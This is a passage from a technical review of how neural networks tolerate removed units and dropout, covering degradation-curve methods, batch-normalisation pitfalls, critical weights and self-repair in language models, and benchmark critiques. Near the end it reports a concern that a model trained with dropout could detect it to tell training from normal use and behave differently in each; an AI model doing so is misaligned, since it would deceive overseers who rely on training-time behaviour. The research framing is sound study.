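A unit's selectivity for each class also helps predict which class suffers most when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on three networks to make this prediction. On two other networks, it picked the right class out of 365 for 38 percent of the units, compared with about 0.3 percent for random guessing.

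The two groups still disagree about whether selective units are useful. Ablation can't settle this, because it shows only what a trained network depends on. A network may fail on youth hostels without its bed unit, yet another network could learn to recognise them without such a unit. Leavitt and Morcos addressed this question in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) by adding a term to the training loss that raises or lowers the selectivity of all units. According to *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), lowering selectivity in image networks did little harm to test accuracy and sometimes improved it, while raising selectivity harmed accuracy significantly.

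Networks therefore don't seem to need highly selective units to classify well, even if many networks develop such units and then rely on them. Selectivity may still matter for robustness, however. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) describes follow-up work in which higher selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to cause errors), while lower selectivity made them more robust to naturally occurring disturbances.

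Zhou and colleagues also tested whether dropout spreads information about classes over more units. They trained a Places network, dropping half the feature maps in its fifth convolutional layer at each training step. Removing any single feature map from that layer then harmed the worst-hit class much less than in a network trained without this dropout. Far fewer of the layer's units matched a recognisable concept.

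The linear theory predicts this, but the network was 2 percentage points less accurate, and removing units from the fourth layer did more damage. Dropout in one layer may therefore shift reliance on individual units to a neighbouring layer without dropout. A robustness test that removes units from only one layer would miss such a shift.

### Does tolerance to removal predict generalization?

The rank correlation of 0.914 came from networks that differed only in learning rate and batch size. Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea on more varied networks in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*. Their 324 convolutional networks, all trained on CIFAR-10, differed in width, depth, dropout rate, weight decay and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). They removed single weights instead of whole units. Their measure, prunability,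 is the smallest share of the weights that a network can keep without its training loss rising by more than 10 percent.

They compared each measure with the generalization gap, the difference between the error on new data and the error on the training data. They scored each measure with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of networks that the measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Removing the smallest weights first gave a tau of 0.65, or about 82 percent of pairs in the right order. Removing random weights gave 0.58. If the data are roughly normally distributed, the 0.914 reported by Morcos and colleagues corresponds to a tau of about 0.75, which is closer to these results.

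The score changes a great deal when the networks being compared differ in only one setting:

| Measure | All networks | Only dropout rate differs | Only depth differs | Only width differs | Only weight decay differs | Only augmentation differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the smallest weights | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Removing random weights | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
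| Adding noise to the weights | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Margins | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Tolerance to removal predicts generalization well when the networks differ in dropout rate, but hardly at all when they differ in weight decay or augmentation. This makes the overall score less impressive, because dropout both trains a network to work with parts missing and reduces overfitting. Tolerance and generalization would then rise together even if neither caused the other. Kuhn and colleagues ran a statistical test for a direct causal link with generalization and found only weak evidence for prunability, but stronger evidence for margins.

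Margins also predicted the gap better overall. This supports the simpler explanation of the memorisation experiments, that a network fails early because its margins are small. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the margin measure combines several statistics from different layers, takes more computation, and has to be fitted to networks trained on the same dataset.

Prunability predicted test loss better than margins did in one difficult case, double descent, where test loss falls, rises and then falls again as networks get wider. Among convolutional networks of different widths trained on CIFAR-100, prunability had a tau of 0.36 with the test loss, compared with 0.13 for margins. Margins did better on test error, with a tau of 0.43 compared with 0.13 for prunability.

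Whether networks that generalise better are more robust to removal also depends on which units the test removes. Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity*, removed units from a deep layer in order of how strongly they responded to a class. Networks that generalised better lost accuracy on that class sooner when the most active units were removed first, the opposite of what happens with random removal. They kept their accuracy for longer when the least active units were removed first.

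A network that generalises well seems to use a small group of units for each class, while a memorising network seems to need most of its units for every class. Relying on a few units should increase the variance under random removal, so another factor must compensate. Larger margins would do so. Alternatively, the contributions in a memorising network may have opposite signs and largely cancel, as in the earlier example with 50 positive and 50 negative units. Neither study measured the contributions of individual units, so this remains a guess.

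Zhao and Zhang combined the results of the two removal orders into an estimate of the generalization gap. They fitted it to 72 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested it on eight others, where it was typically off by about 5 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell a very good network from a very bad one. Their networks' error on new images ranged from 29 to 99 percent, partly because some had been trained on shuffled labels. Differences between several good networks are smaller and harder to detect.

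In Salah and Yevick's work on grokking, the network became tolerant to dropout within a single training run, at about the time it began to generalise. At different points in training, they also ran the network 100 times with a dropout rate of 0.3 and measured how much its test accuracy varied between runs. The variance was close to zero at first, rose sharply as the network started to generalise, then fell back to almost zero. They propose this rise as an early sign of generalisation. But accuracy can't vary much when it is close to 0 or 100 percent, so some rise in between is to be expected. The measurement also uses test accuracy, which shows directly whether the network generalises.

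Pan and colleagues' results show that the relationship can even reverse. Beyond the critical rate, more training data raise the loss, so ranking their networks by loss would put those trained on the least data first, although they generalise worst in normal use. Ranking by accuracy wouldn't reliably give the right order either, because accuracy hardly depends on the amount of data at those rates. Networks that generalise well may therefore tolerate moderate removal better but lose that advantage when most of their units are missing.

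## How should a degradation curve be measured, and what can it miss?

The same trained network can give quite different degradation curves, depending on how the tester removes units and scores the remaining network. The right method often depends on the kind of failure the tester has in mind.

A test of Monte Carlo dropout should rescale the surviving activations, as the network does in use, but a test for hardware failures should not. Measuring the curve with and without rescaling helps separate the effect of losing what the removed units detected from the effect of a smaller total input to the next layer.

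The number of missing units can be exact or random. Morcos and colleagues removed units one after another, so each point on their curves has an exact number missing. Dropout decides independently for each unit, so the number varies between masks. If exactly a share p of n units is missing and the rest are rescaled, the variance of a single sum is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{n}{n-1}\sum_i (c_i-\bar c)^2 ,$$

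where c̄ is the average contribution. With 100 equal contributions and exactly half the units missing, the rescaled output never varies, while independent masks give it a standard deviation of 10 percent. If one unit contributes everything, both methods give the same variance. Fixing the number therefore removes only the noise from the changing count, which matters most in narrow layers.

### What to put in a removed unit's place

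Instead of setting a removed unit to zero, a tester can give it its average activation or the activation it had on some other input. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest, so its average is 1:

| Replacement | Inputs on which the activation changes | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 10 |
| The unit's average | 100% | 9 |
| Its value on another random input | 18% | 18 |

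In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that replacing units' activations with their averages did significantly more damage than replacing them with zero, even though no other constant gives a smaller mean squared change. The table shows a possible reason. Zero leaves this unit unchanged on most inputs, while the average sets it to a weak activation that it never produces. With hundreds of units replaced, the next layer may receive a combination unlike anything it received in training.

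Zero is a poor replacement value for a unit that is always strongly active. If an activation stays between 4.9 and 5.1, it carries little information about the input, but setting it to zero removes a nearly constant amount that the next layer was trained to receive. Replacing it with its average or a sampled value removes only the small variation.

Each sampled value is realistic, but sampling makes the measurement noisier. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the outputs of whole layers in a language model with the outputs those layers produced on 15 other inputs. On average, this removed the layer's contribution as intended, but the effect varied substantially across the 15 replacements, so a single sampled value would be unreliable.

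### Layers, data and scoring

Morcos and colleagues found that, in all three of their networks, removing units from early layers did more damage than removing them from later ones. Their curves for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet cover only the last three layers, so they probably make those networks look more robust than a test of every layer would. A separate curve for each layer shows where a network is fragile, while a curve for all layers together reflects how damage compounds across layers.

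A degradation curve measured on training data shows how well a network retains what it has fitted as neurons are removed. On test data, a network that generalises poorly starts at a lower accuracy, so its curve can differ from another network's even if removal does the same damage to both. Test data are the natural choice for predicting performance in use, provided the report also gives the accuracy with no neurons removed.

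Monte Carlo dropout averages the predictions of many passes before scoring them. A robustness test should score each pass and average the scores, because a device with broken neurons has only one damaged network. If a single pass in a two-class problem gets an image right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote over 101 passes gets it right about 98 percent of the time. The vote's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how any one damaged network performs.

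Averaging the passes' probabilities before computing the loss also lowers it. If two passes assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct class, their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. The average probability is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69.

### Why batch normalization interferes

During training, batch normalization standardises each unit's values with the mean and variance of the current batch. It also keeps running averages of both, which it uses after training. Dropout changes the variance of the values that reach batch normalization, so the stored averages fit only the dropout rate used in training.

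Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, calculated the mismatch for dropout placed directly before batch normalization. Let c and v be the mean and variance of an activation without dropout. With inverted rescaling, dropout at rate p leaves the mean at c but changes the variance to

$$\frac{c^2+v}{1-p} - c^2 .$$

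(Li and colleagues write p for the share of units kept.) They studied networks trained with dropout and tested without it, but the formula also covers changes to the evaluation rate. The table gives the actual variance divided by the stored one when c and v are both 1:

| Evaluation rate | Trained without dropout | Trained at a rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
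| 0.9 | 19 | 6.3 |

Monte Carlo dropout at the training rate avoids the mismatch, but a robustness test that varies the rate does not. In a network trained without dropout, evaluating at a rate of 0.9 makes the standard deviation of the normalized activations more than four times as large as usual. Some of the measured damage then comes from outdated normalization statistics.

Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by training four kinds of convolutional network with half the units dropped just before some of the batch normalization layers. They turned dropout off, kept all the weights fixed, and ran the training images through each network again to update the stored means and variances. These are the error rates on CIFAR-100, in percent:

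| Network | Trained without dropout | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 0.5, statistics updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet | 23.73 | 32.45 | 26.57 |
| ResNeXt | 17.78 | 19.04 | 18.24 |
| Wide ResNet | 19.17 | 21.08 | 20.70 |
| DenseNet | 22.58 | 31.45 | 26.98 |

Updating the statistics removed about two-thirds of the extra error in PreResNet and half of it in DenseNet. The rest must have another cause. Perhaps so much dropout made these networks harder to train. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) had already used a similar correction in *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization*. After training, they turned dropout off and updated the stored variances.

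The mismatch is smaller if a layer of weights lies between dropout and batch normalization, especially in a wide network. Batch normalization then receives weighted sums of many units, in which the independent noise from the units' masks partly averages out. With this arrangement and a dropout rate of 0.5, the error on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.02 to 5.85 percent in PreResNet but fell from 3.97 to 3.81 percent in Wide ResNet.

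A tester measuring a degradation curve can keep the stored statistics or update them at every evaluation rate. Keeping them shows how the network would perform if units failed in use, while updating them shows how well the remaining units could still do the task with a corrected scale. The update needs only a pass through the training images, without labels or weight changes.

A more basic mistake is to turn on dropout by switching the whole network to training mode. In PyTorch, this also makes batch normalization use the current batch's statistics, so the prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch. It also updates the stored averages, which changes the network for later inputs.

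Batch normalization in training mode can do severe damage if the batch consists of copies of one input, which is a convenient way to run many Monte Carlo passes at once. In a fully connected network, the copies are identical until they reach the first dropout layer. In any batch normalization before that layer, each unit's batch mean equals its value for every copy, so subtracting the mean leaves zero, whatever the input was. Setting the whole network to evaluation mode and then switching only the dropout modules back to training mode avoids this.

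### What an average over random masks hides

Suppose a network has 1,000 units and an accuracy of 98 percent, and guessing would give 10 percent. One unit is critical, and the network can only guess without it. Losing a few of the others does no harm. A test that removes 10 random units includes the critical one in 1 percent of cases, so the average accuracy is

$$0.99 \times 98 + 0.01 \times 10 = 97.12 .$$

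Removing 1 percent of the units at random lowers the score by about 0.9 points on average, while deliberately removing the critical unit lowers it by 88. A network that loses 0.9 points whichever 10 units are removed would have the same average, even though no failure of 10 units could disable it.

The distribution of accuracy across masks distinguishes the two networks if the tester keeps each mask fixed for the whole test set. In the network with a critical unit, 99 masks out of 100 give 98 percent accuracy and the other gives 10 percent, so the standard deviation is 8.8 points. If every image gets a fresh mask, the failures are scattered across the test set, and each run through 10,000 images gives about 97.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.17 points between runs.

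Software differs in how it draws dropout masks. Srivastava and colleagues describe a new mask for each training example, while *Excitation Dropout* (Zunino, Bargal and colleagues, 2018) describes standard dropout with one mask for a whole batch. The safest approach for a robustness test is to generate the masks separately and apply each one to every test image.

Detecting rare failures also requires many masks. Suppose a failure occurs only when one critical unit is removed. If each random mask removes 1 percent of the units, 20 masks have an 18 percent chance of removing the critical unit at least once. The chance rises to 63 percent with 100 masks and 95 percent with 300. Removing all the units one after another in random order always reaches the critical unit eventually. The sudden drop shows in each individual curve but not in their average, so both are worth plotting.

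Saving the masks can also identify the critical unit. Suppose the network fails under three masks that each remove 10 units. All three remove the critical unit, and the chance that they all remove any other unit is less than one in a thousand.

### Removing the most relevant units first

A targeted curve removes units in order of estimated importance. Finding the most damaging set is usually impossible, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 units from 1,000. The damage measured with any practical ranking is therefore only a lower bound on the worst case.

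Zunino and colleagues rank neurons by relevance to the correct class. They assign the correct output a relevance of 1 and divide it among the neurons in the layer below in proportion to each neuron's activation times its weight, ignoring negative weights. They repeat this down to the layer they want to test, where the relevances again add up to 1.

Their training method, excitation dropout, also uses this ranking. A neuron with relevance r, in a layer of N neurons with a base dropout rate of p, is switched off with probability

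$$\frac{p\,(N-1)\,r}{(pN-1)\,r + 1 - p} .$$

The probability of dropping a neuron is 0 if it has no relevance, the base rate p if it has an equal share (1/N), and 1 if it has all the relevance. With ten neurons and p = 0.5, a neuron with half the relevance is dropped 90 percent of the time. The network therefore has to learn to work without the neurons it currently uses most.

After training, Zunino and colleagues removed neurons from one fully connected layer in three orders: most relevant first, least relevant first, and random. They measured the probability that the network assigned to the correct class on three sets of photographs and one set of video frames. In every test, this probability fell much more slowly in networks trained with excitation dropout than in those trained with standard dropout or no dropout.

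The targeted curves are easy to misread because their horizontal axis shows the share of relevance removed, not the share of neurons. Removing half the relevance takes many neurons if it is spread widely, but only a few if it is concentrated. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the most relevant neuron in the layer of 2,048 typically had 1.1 percent of the relevance with standard dropout and 0.3 percent with excitation dropout. No neuron seems to have dominated that layer, even with standard dropout, although relevance is only an estimate of the damage from removal.

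### Critical weights in language models

The clearest examples of extreme dependence come from large language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Their usual score is perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single weight can raise perplexity a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Apple, where the research took place, reports that Llama-7B cannot produce meaningful text without one particular weight in an early layer. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some of them larger, does little harm. The critical weight produces a very large activation that persists through the later layers and makes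 common words such as "the" less likely. Without that weight, those words displace meaningful ones.

These experiments remove single weights, whereas dropout removes units. A weight has no effect if the unit that feeds it is off, so a model with a critical weight probably also has a critical unit. Random removal would be a poor way to find either. If a model has 7 billion weights and one is critical, a weight removed at random has a one in 7 billion chance of being that one.

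A targeted test can also miss critical weights if the ranking is wrong. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified in five models, and perplexity rose by a factor of several hundred or more in each. In five other models, they removed the two largest weights, with almost no effect. They conclude that the collapse doesn't occur in all language models, but the experiment changed both the models and the method of choosing weights. The results show that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance, but leave open whether the second five models have critical weights.

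Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, give reason to think that some of them do. They added noise to a model's input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and set the top ones to zero until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Removing four neurons was enough in the instruction-tuned versions of two models that Subramanian and colleagues had found unaffected. In the smaller one, perplexity rose from 18 to about 1.6 million.

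When Qin and colleagues removed neurons from a model with 70 billion weights, the probability it gave to "Paris" as the capital of France was 0.74 after one removal, 0.46 after two and 0.000005 after three. They call this a phase transition. The three neurons may back each other up, or the third may be critical on its own. Removing only the third would test this. Their definition of a neuron must also be unusually broad, because they count 1.1 billion neurons in a model with 72 billion weights, or about 65 weights per neuron. A neuron in such a model normally has thousands.

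Similar concentration can occur at a larger scale. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes models built from many sub-networks, called experts, and reports that a very small number of them are crucial.

The choice of score also affects how serious the damage appears. Subramanian and colleagues removed two weights from each of two OLMo models, and perplexity rose above 40,000 in both. Accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 60.6 to 27.0 percent in the smaller model, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, but only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent in the larger one. A model that is useless for writing text can still often rank the right answer above three wrong ones, so accuracy alone would have hidden much of the damage to the larger model.

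### Compensation by later layers

Removing a unit can also make it look less important than it is, because later parts of the network may compensate for its removal. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a language model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. Each layer of the model adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the logits. They could therefore compare how much a layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer with how much that logit falls when they remove the layer.

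When McGrath and colleagues removed a layer, the logit of the preferred answer fell by less than the layer's own contribution for most prompts and layers, even though removing a layer can also disrupt those after it. When they removed an attention layer, which carries information between positions in the text, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late layers that normally lower this logit also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

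Suppose a layer adds 2 to the logit and later layers restore 1.4 when it is missing. Removing it alone lowers the logit by only 0.6, so a ranking based on single removals would place it below a less important layer that adds 1 and has no backup. Removing the layer together with its backups would show the full loss of 2.

The model in this experiment was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for this kind of backup, although earlier researchers had suggested it as the cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break parts of a network by accident, which would reward backups much as dropout does, but they have not tested this.

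Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models of several families and sizes compensate when a single attention head (a component of an attention layer) is removed. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the loss. One cause is layer normalization, which divides a layer's values by their overall size. If removing a head reduces that size, the division makes the remaining values larger than they would otherwise be. Networks with layer normalization therefore partly rescale themselves, even when the test does not rescale the remaining neurons.

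Random removal can expose backups only when it removes a large share of the units. If two units among 1,000 can replace each other, removing 10 at random removes both in about one case in 11,000. Removing half the units removes both in about a quarter of cases, but so many other units are also missing that the cause of the damage is hard to identify. Removing suspected backups together is more informative. If removing two units does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, each can compensate for the loss of the other.

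### A measurement protocol

1. Choose the replacement and scaling to match the failure of interest. For broken hardware, use zero without rescaling. For dropout, use zero with rescaling. To study the information a unit carries, use values from many other inputs.
2. Put the network in evaluation mode and turn on only the dropout modules, or apply the masks directly. Check that a rate of zero reproduces the normal accuracy.
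3. Test several shares of missing units, including small ones such as 1 and 2 percent. Draw about 300 masks for each share, apply each to the same test images, and save the masks. A thousand images are enough to notice a collapse.
4. Score each mask separately, using both accuracy and loss. Plot the average together with the worst 1 and 5 percent of masks.
5. Measure each layer separately, then all layers together. If the network uses batch normalization, repeat the test with updated statistics.
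6. Rank the units on separate data and remove the most important first. Use at least two ranking methods, and recalculate the ranking after each removal if the cost allows.
7. Remove groups of units that may back each other up, and compare the damage with the sum of their separate effects.

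## What does evaluation-time dropout show about language models?

Most of the networks discussed so far classify images or predict a single number. Language models are far larger, and many recent ones were trained without dropout. Their architecture, the transformer, also has several places where dropout can be applied.

### Where dropout can act in a transformer

A transformer keeps a running total for each token, a list of numbers that every layer adds to in two steps. First, the attention part gives each token information from other tokens by assigning them weights that add up to 1 and taking a weighted sum of numbers computed from them. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. Then the feed-forward part, also called the MLP, processes each token separately through a hidden layer of ordinary units.

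Dropout can remove attention weights, hidden units in the feed-forward part, or entries of either part's output before it is added to the residual stream. Removing an attention weight stops one token from attending to another in one head. The variance formula for a single sum also applies to attention, so if every token contributes the same value, the output of a head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens has a tenth of the standard deviation of the output of a head that attends to only one. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the head that attends to one token loses that token in a tenth of the passes.

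Removing entries of an output is milder in one respect, because the running total still contains everything that earlier layers added. Each entry sums contributions from many hidden units, so it isn't a unit in the earlier sense. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tried several placements in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* and found little difference between them. But they measured whether a model could identify which sentence they had disturbed, not how accurate it remained.

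### Are current models trained with dropout?

Smaller, older transformers such as BERT are usually trained with a dropout rate of 0.1. Fornasiere and colleagues report that many recent language models omit dropout, while others still use it. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* that the widely used Llama models have no dropout layers.

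The likely reason is that dropout mainly prevents overfitting, which is a smaller problem for a model that sees most of its training text only once. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) tested this by training language models at dropout rates from 0 to 0.4. High rates harmed models trained on text with little repetition, but greatly reduced the damage from extreme repetition. Dropout may therefore become more common again if developers run short of new text.

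Some large models do use classic dropout. Fornasiere and colleagues cite the technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 as an example. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, that model has about a trillion weights, of which 35 billion are active at a time.

Turning on dropout in a model trained without it is a case of injected dropout. Switching the model to training mode changes nothing if it has no dropout layers or their rate is set to zero. Every pass then gives the same result, which a user could mistake for perfect certainty.

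### A benchmark of 19 small models

In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) compared 19 transformers with about 4 to 355 million weights. They fine-tuned (further trained) each one to label two kinds of items true or false. The "memory" items pair a question and a short passage with either the right answer or the answer to another question. The "reasoning" items pair the start of an everyday scene with either its real continuation or a wrong one.

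They ran each model 100 times in each of five settings and calculated the accuracy of every pass separately. These are the averages over the 19 models:

| Attention rate | Feed-forward rate | Memory accuracy | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.804 | 0.508 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.792 | 0.492 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.479 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.538 | 0.494 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.497 |

Memory accuracy fell by 27 percentage points between the first and last rows of the paper's table, and reasoning accuracy fell by 1. The paper's conclusion instead gives 8.7 and 2.3 points, which doesn't match the table. Caiado and Hahsler suggest that recalling facts depends on precise activations, while reasoning uses redundant ones that survive dropout.

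The reasoning scores can't show how well reasoning withstands dropout, because they were close to chance from the start. Half the items are true, so guessing gives 0.5, and the models averaged 0.508 before any dropout. On the memory items, their average fell from 0.304 above chance to 0.033 above it, a loss of nearly 90 percent of the above-chance score. One model, deberta-v3-small, did score 0.669 on reasoning at a dropout rate of 0.1. Its score at 0.6 would be a much better test, but the paper gives results for the higher rates only as averages over all 19 models.

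The memory items are also a questionable test of memory. The model receives a passage with the question, so it may only need to find the answer there. Many wrong answers, such as the name of a river when the question asks for a date, are probably easy to reject without knowing any facts.

#### Stability and chance

Caiado and Hahsler measure stability by the standard deviation of accuracy across passes, and report that some small models are perfectly stable. But a model that answers "true" to everything scores exactly 0.5 in every pass, so its standard deviation is also zero. GPT-Neo-125M is one of the models with a reported standard deviation of 0.000. The paper doesn't give this model's accuracy, so it may have been stable only because it gave the same answer to every question. Or the dropout settings may never have taken effect in that model.

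At the other extreme, a model that guesses afresh on every item in every pass would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} = 0.035 .$$

The 200 is the number of test items; the other 800 of the 1,000 items mentioned in the abstract were used for training. The least stable models had standard deviations close to the value given above. One was roberta-base-squad2, a model already specialised in answering questions, whose accuracy fell from 0.735 with dropout off to 0.497 at a rate of 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.031. Another, albert-base-v2, fell from 0.640 to 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.034, so both models were doing little more than guessing with dropout on.

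These two falls are real failures, but the abstract says that 53 percent of the models "suffer severe accuracy degradation" at this rate. That figure includes all ten models that did better with dropout off, however small the difference. Only three lost 10 points or more, and the fifth-largest loss was 4.4 points. If the scores differed only by chance, about half the models would still do better without dropout.

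#### Was the training rate fixed?

A robustness test must use the same trained weights at every evaluation dropout rate. The paper describes fine-tuning each model and then evaluating it in five settings, which suggests that the weights stayed the same. But it also says that the dropout rates were set in each model's configuration before the model was loaded, and it doesn't give the rate used during fine-tuning. If the loaded models had not yet been fine-tuned, each setting had its own fine-tuning run, and the comparison mixes the effects of the training and evaluation rates.

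The published numbers give some reason to suspect this. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the five largest accuracy losses add up to 59.5 percentage points, but average accuracy over all 19 models fell by only 1.4 points, or about 27 points in total. The other 14 models must therefore have gained about 33 points, an average of more than 2 points each. Adding noise to fixed weights could improve a few models by luck, but an average gain this large is surprising. It would be less surprising if the settings came from separate training runs, since fine-tuning on only 800 examples can give quite different results each time.

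Separate runs could also explain the collapse of roberta-base-squad2. A network fine-tuned with the usual dropout rate of 0.1 has trained under that noise, so it shouldn't drop to chance when the same noise stays on. A run that failed to learn the task would score about 0.5 and give nearly random answers. The model may also have been fine-tuned without dropout, and the paper doesn't contain enough information to choose between these explanations.

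A smaller problem is that albert-base-v2's accuracy varied between passes even with dropout supposedly off, with a standard deviation of 0.0129. Identical weights and inputs should give identical answers, so some dropout layer probably stayed on.

#### What the benchmark says about uncertainty

Caiado and Hahsler advise against Monte Carlo dropout for specialised models, but their experiment doesn't test that method. They never average the passes into one prediction or check whether predictions vary more across passes on items the model gets wrong. They compare the model with dropout off to single passes with dropout on, which suits a robustness test.

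Averaging can give a different result in the same family of models. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a DeBERTa-v3 classifier to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a language model's output. Adding Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes raised the classifier's accuracy from 91.3 to 93.2 percent, which removes about a fifth of the errors. The classifier is a small model that checks the text of larger ones, so the result isn't evidence about dropout inside a large model.

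### Dropout in models with billions of weights

Fornasiere and colleagues applied dropout to eight models with 8 to 36 billion weights. According to the models' documentation, none was trained with dropout. They masked the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts in every layer, with rescaling, but only at the tokens of one sentence. Then they asked the models an easy question about two sentences, such as which one was about animals.

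All the models answered almost perfectly at low rates. The table shows the highest rate before accuracy fell below 95 percent:

| Model | Highest dropout rate |
|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.86 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.68 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.52 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.46 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.46 |

The two smallest models tolerated the least dropout, but models of similar size also differed widely. The developers of Olmo3.1-32B publish versions from several stages of training, and the one from before any fine-tuning tolerated a dropout rate of 0.72. The model's tolerance therefore came from pretraining, the first stage, when a model learns to predict text.

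The test is very easy, which may help explain why these rates are so high for models that never trained with dropout. If the undisturbed sentence is about a city, the other one must be about animals, so a model could answer correctly without understanding any of the disturbed sentence. The question was also free of dropout, and the answer was a single letter.

Liu and colleagues found that a model tolerated dropout much less when it had to write out its reasoning. They dropped 1 percent of the feed-forward outputs in the upper layers while the model answered multiple-choice questions about common sense. Accuracy fell from 70.1 to 67.5 percent, or by about 32 of the 1,221 questions. Accuracy was 70.8 percent when they instead added a small random amount to the activations. They suggest that dropout is more destructive because it can remove important information completely. This is plausible,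 especially as a few weights can be critical in some language models, but the two disturbances weren't matched in strength.

A small chance of error at each token adds up over a long answer. If a disturbance has a 0.5 percent chance of making the reasoning go wrong at each token, it will do so in 39 percent of 100-token answers, compared with 0.5 percent of one-token answers.

Fornasiere and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether models can recognise dropout. They showed a model two sentences, applied dropout to one and asked which one it was. At high enough dropout rates, all eight models were right about 80 percent of the time or more, and most were always right. The models' answers to easy questions rule out the explanation that they pick the sentence with dropout whatever the question. A model's answers may therefore change under dropout partly because it reacts to the disturbance,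 as well as because it loses ability. Fornasiere and colleagues also worry that a model trained with dropout could use it to distinguish training from normal use and behave differently in each, but they didn't test such a model.

Most of the range of model sizes is untested. Caiado and Hahsler stopped at 355 million weights, Liu and colleagues tried only one dropout rate, and Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed only one sentence. Nobody seems to have published a full degradation curve, with dropout on every token, for a model with a billion weights or more. Random dropout seems to be untested above 36 billion weights, because the experiments on models with about 70 billion weights instead removed neurons chosen for their importance.

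### Dropout compared with repeated sampling

A language model can give varied answers without dropout. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. So a user can ask the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of uncertainty.

Semantic entropy, a popular version of this method, first groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other (*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, 2026). If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, the entropy is 1.16 bits, and if they all mean the same thing, it is zero. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that estimates from a few answers are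 too low, because a small sample misses some of the possible meanings.

Monte Carlo dropout and repeated sampling both require generating many answers, but Monte Carlo dropout also requires access to the model's internals. It may have an advantage because it varies the network. Repeated sampling uses one fixed network, so if that network gives a wrong answer a probability close to 1, it will produce that answer almost every time. Different dropout masks might produce different answers, which would show that the original answer is unreliable.

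Liu and colleagues tested this idea with additive noise instead of dropout. For each answer, they drew a list of small positive random numbers and added it to the feed-forward activations in roughly the top third of the layers. They kept the same list for every token, so the whole answer came from one altered network. Ordinary dropout software draws new masks for every token, so the network changes mid-sentence, which fits the Bayesian argument less well.

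They generated ten answers per question, with and without noise, and used the entropy of the answers to predict which questions the model got wrong. The score is the percentage of cases in which a question answered wrongly gets a higher entropy than one answered correctly, so 50 is chance:

| Model | Maths, sampling only | Maths, with noise | Trivia, sampling only | Trivia, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
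| Gemma-2B | 51.4 | 57.1 | 68.7 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.5 | 82.7 | 77.4 | 78.5 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 65.9 | 72.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.9 | 78.5 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
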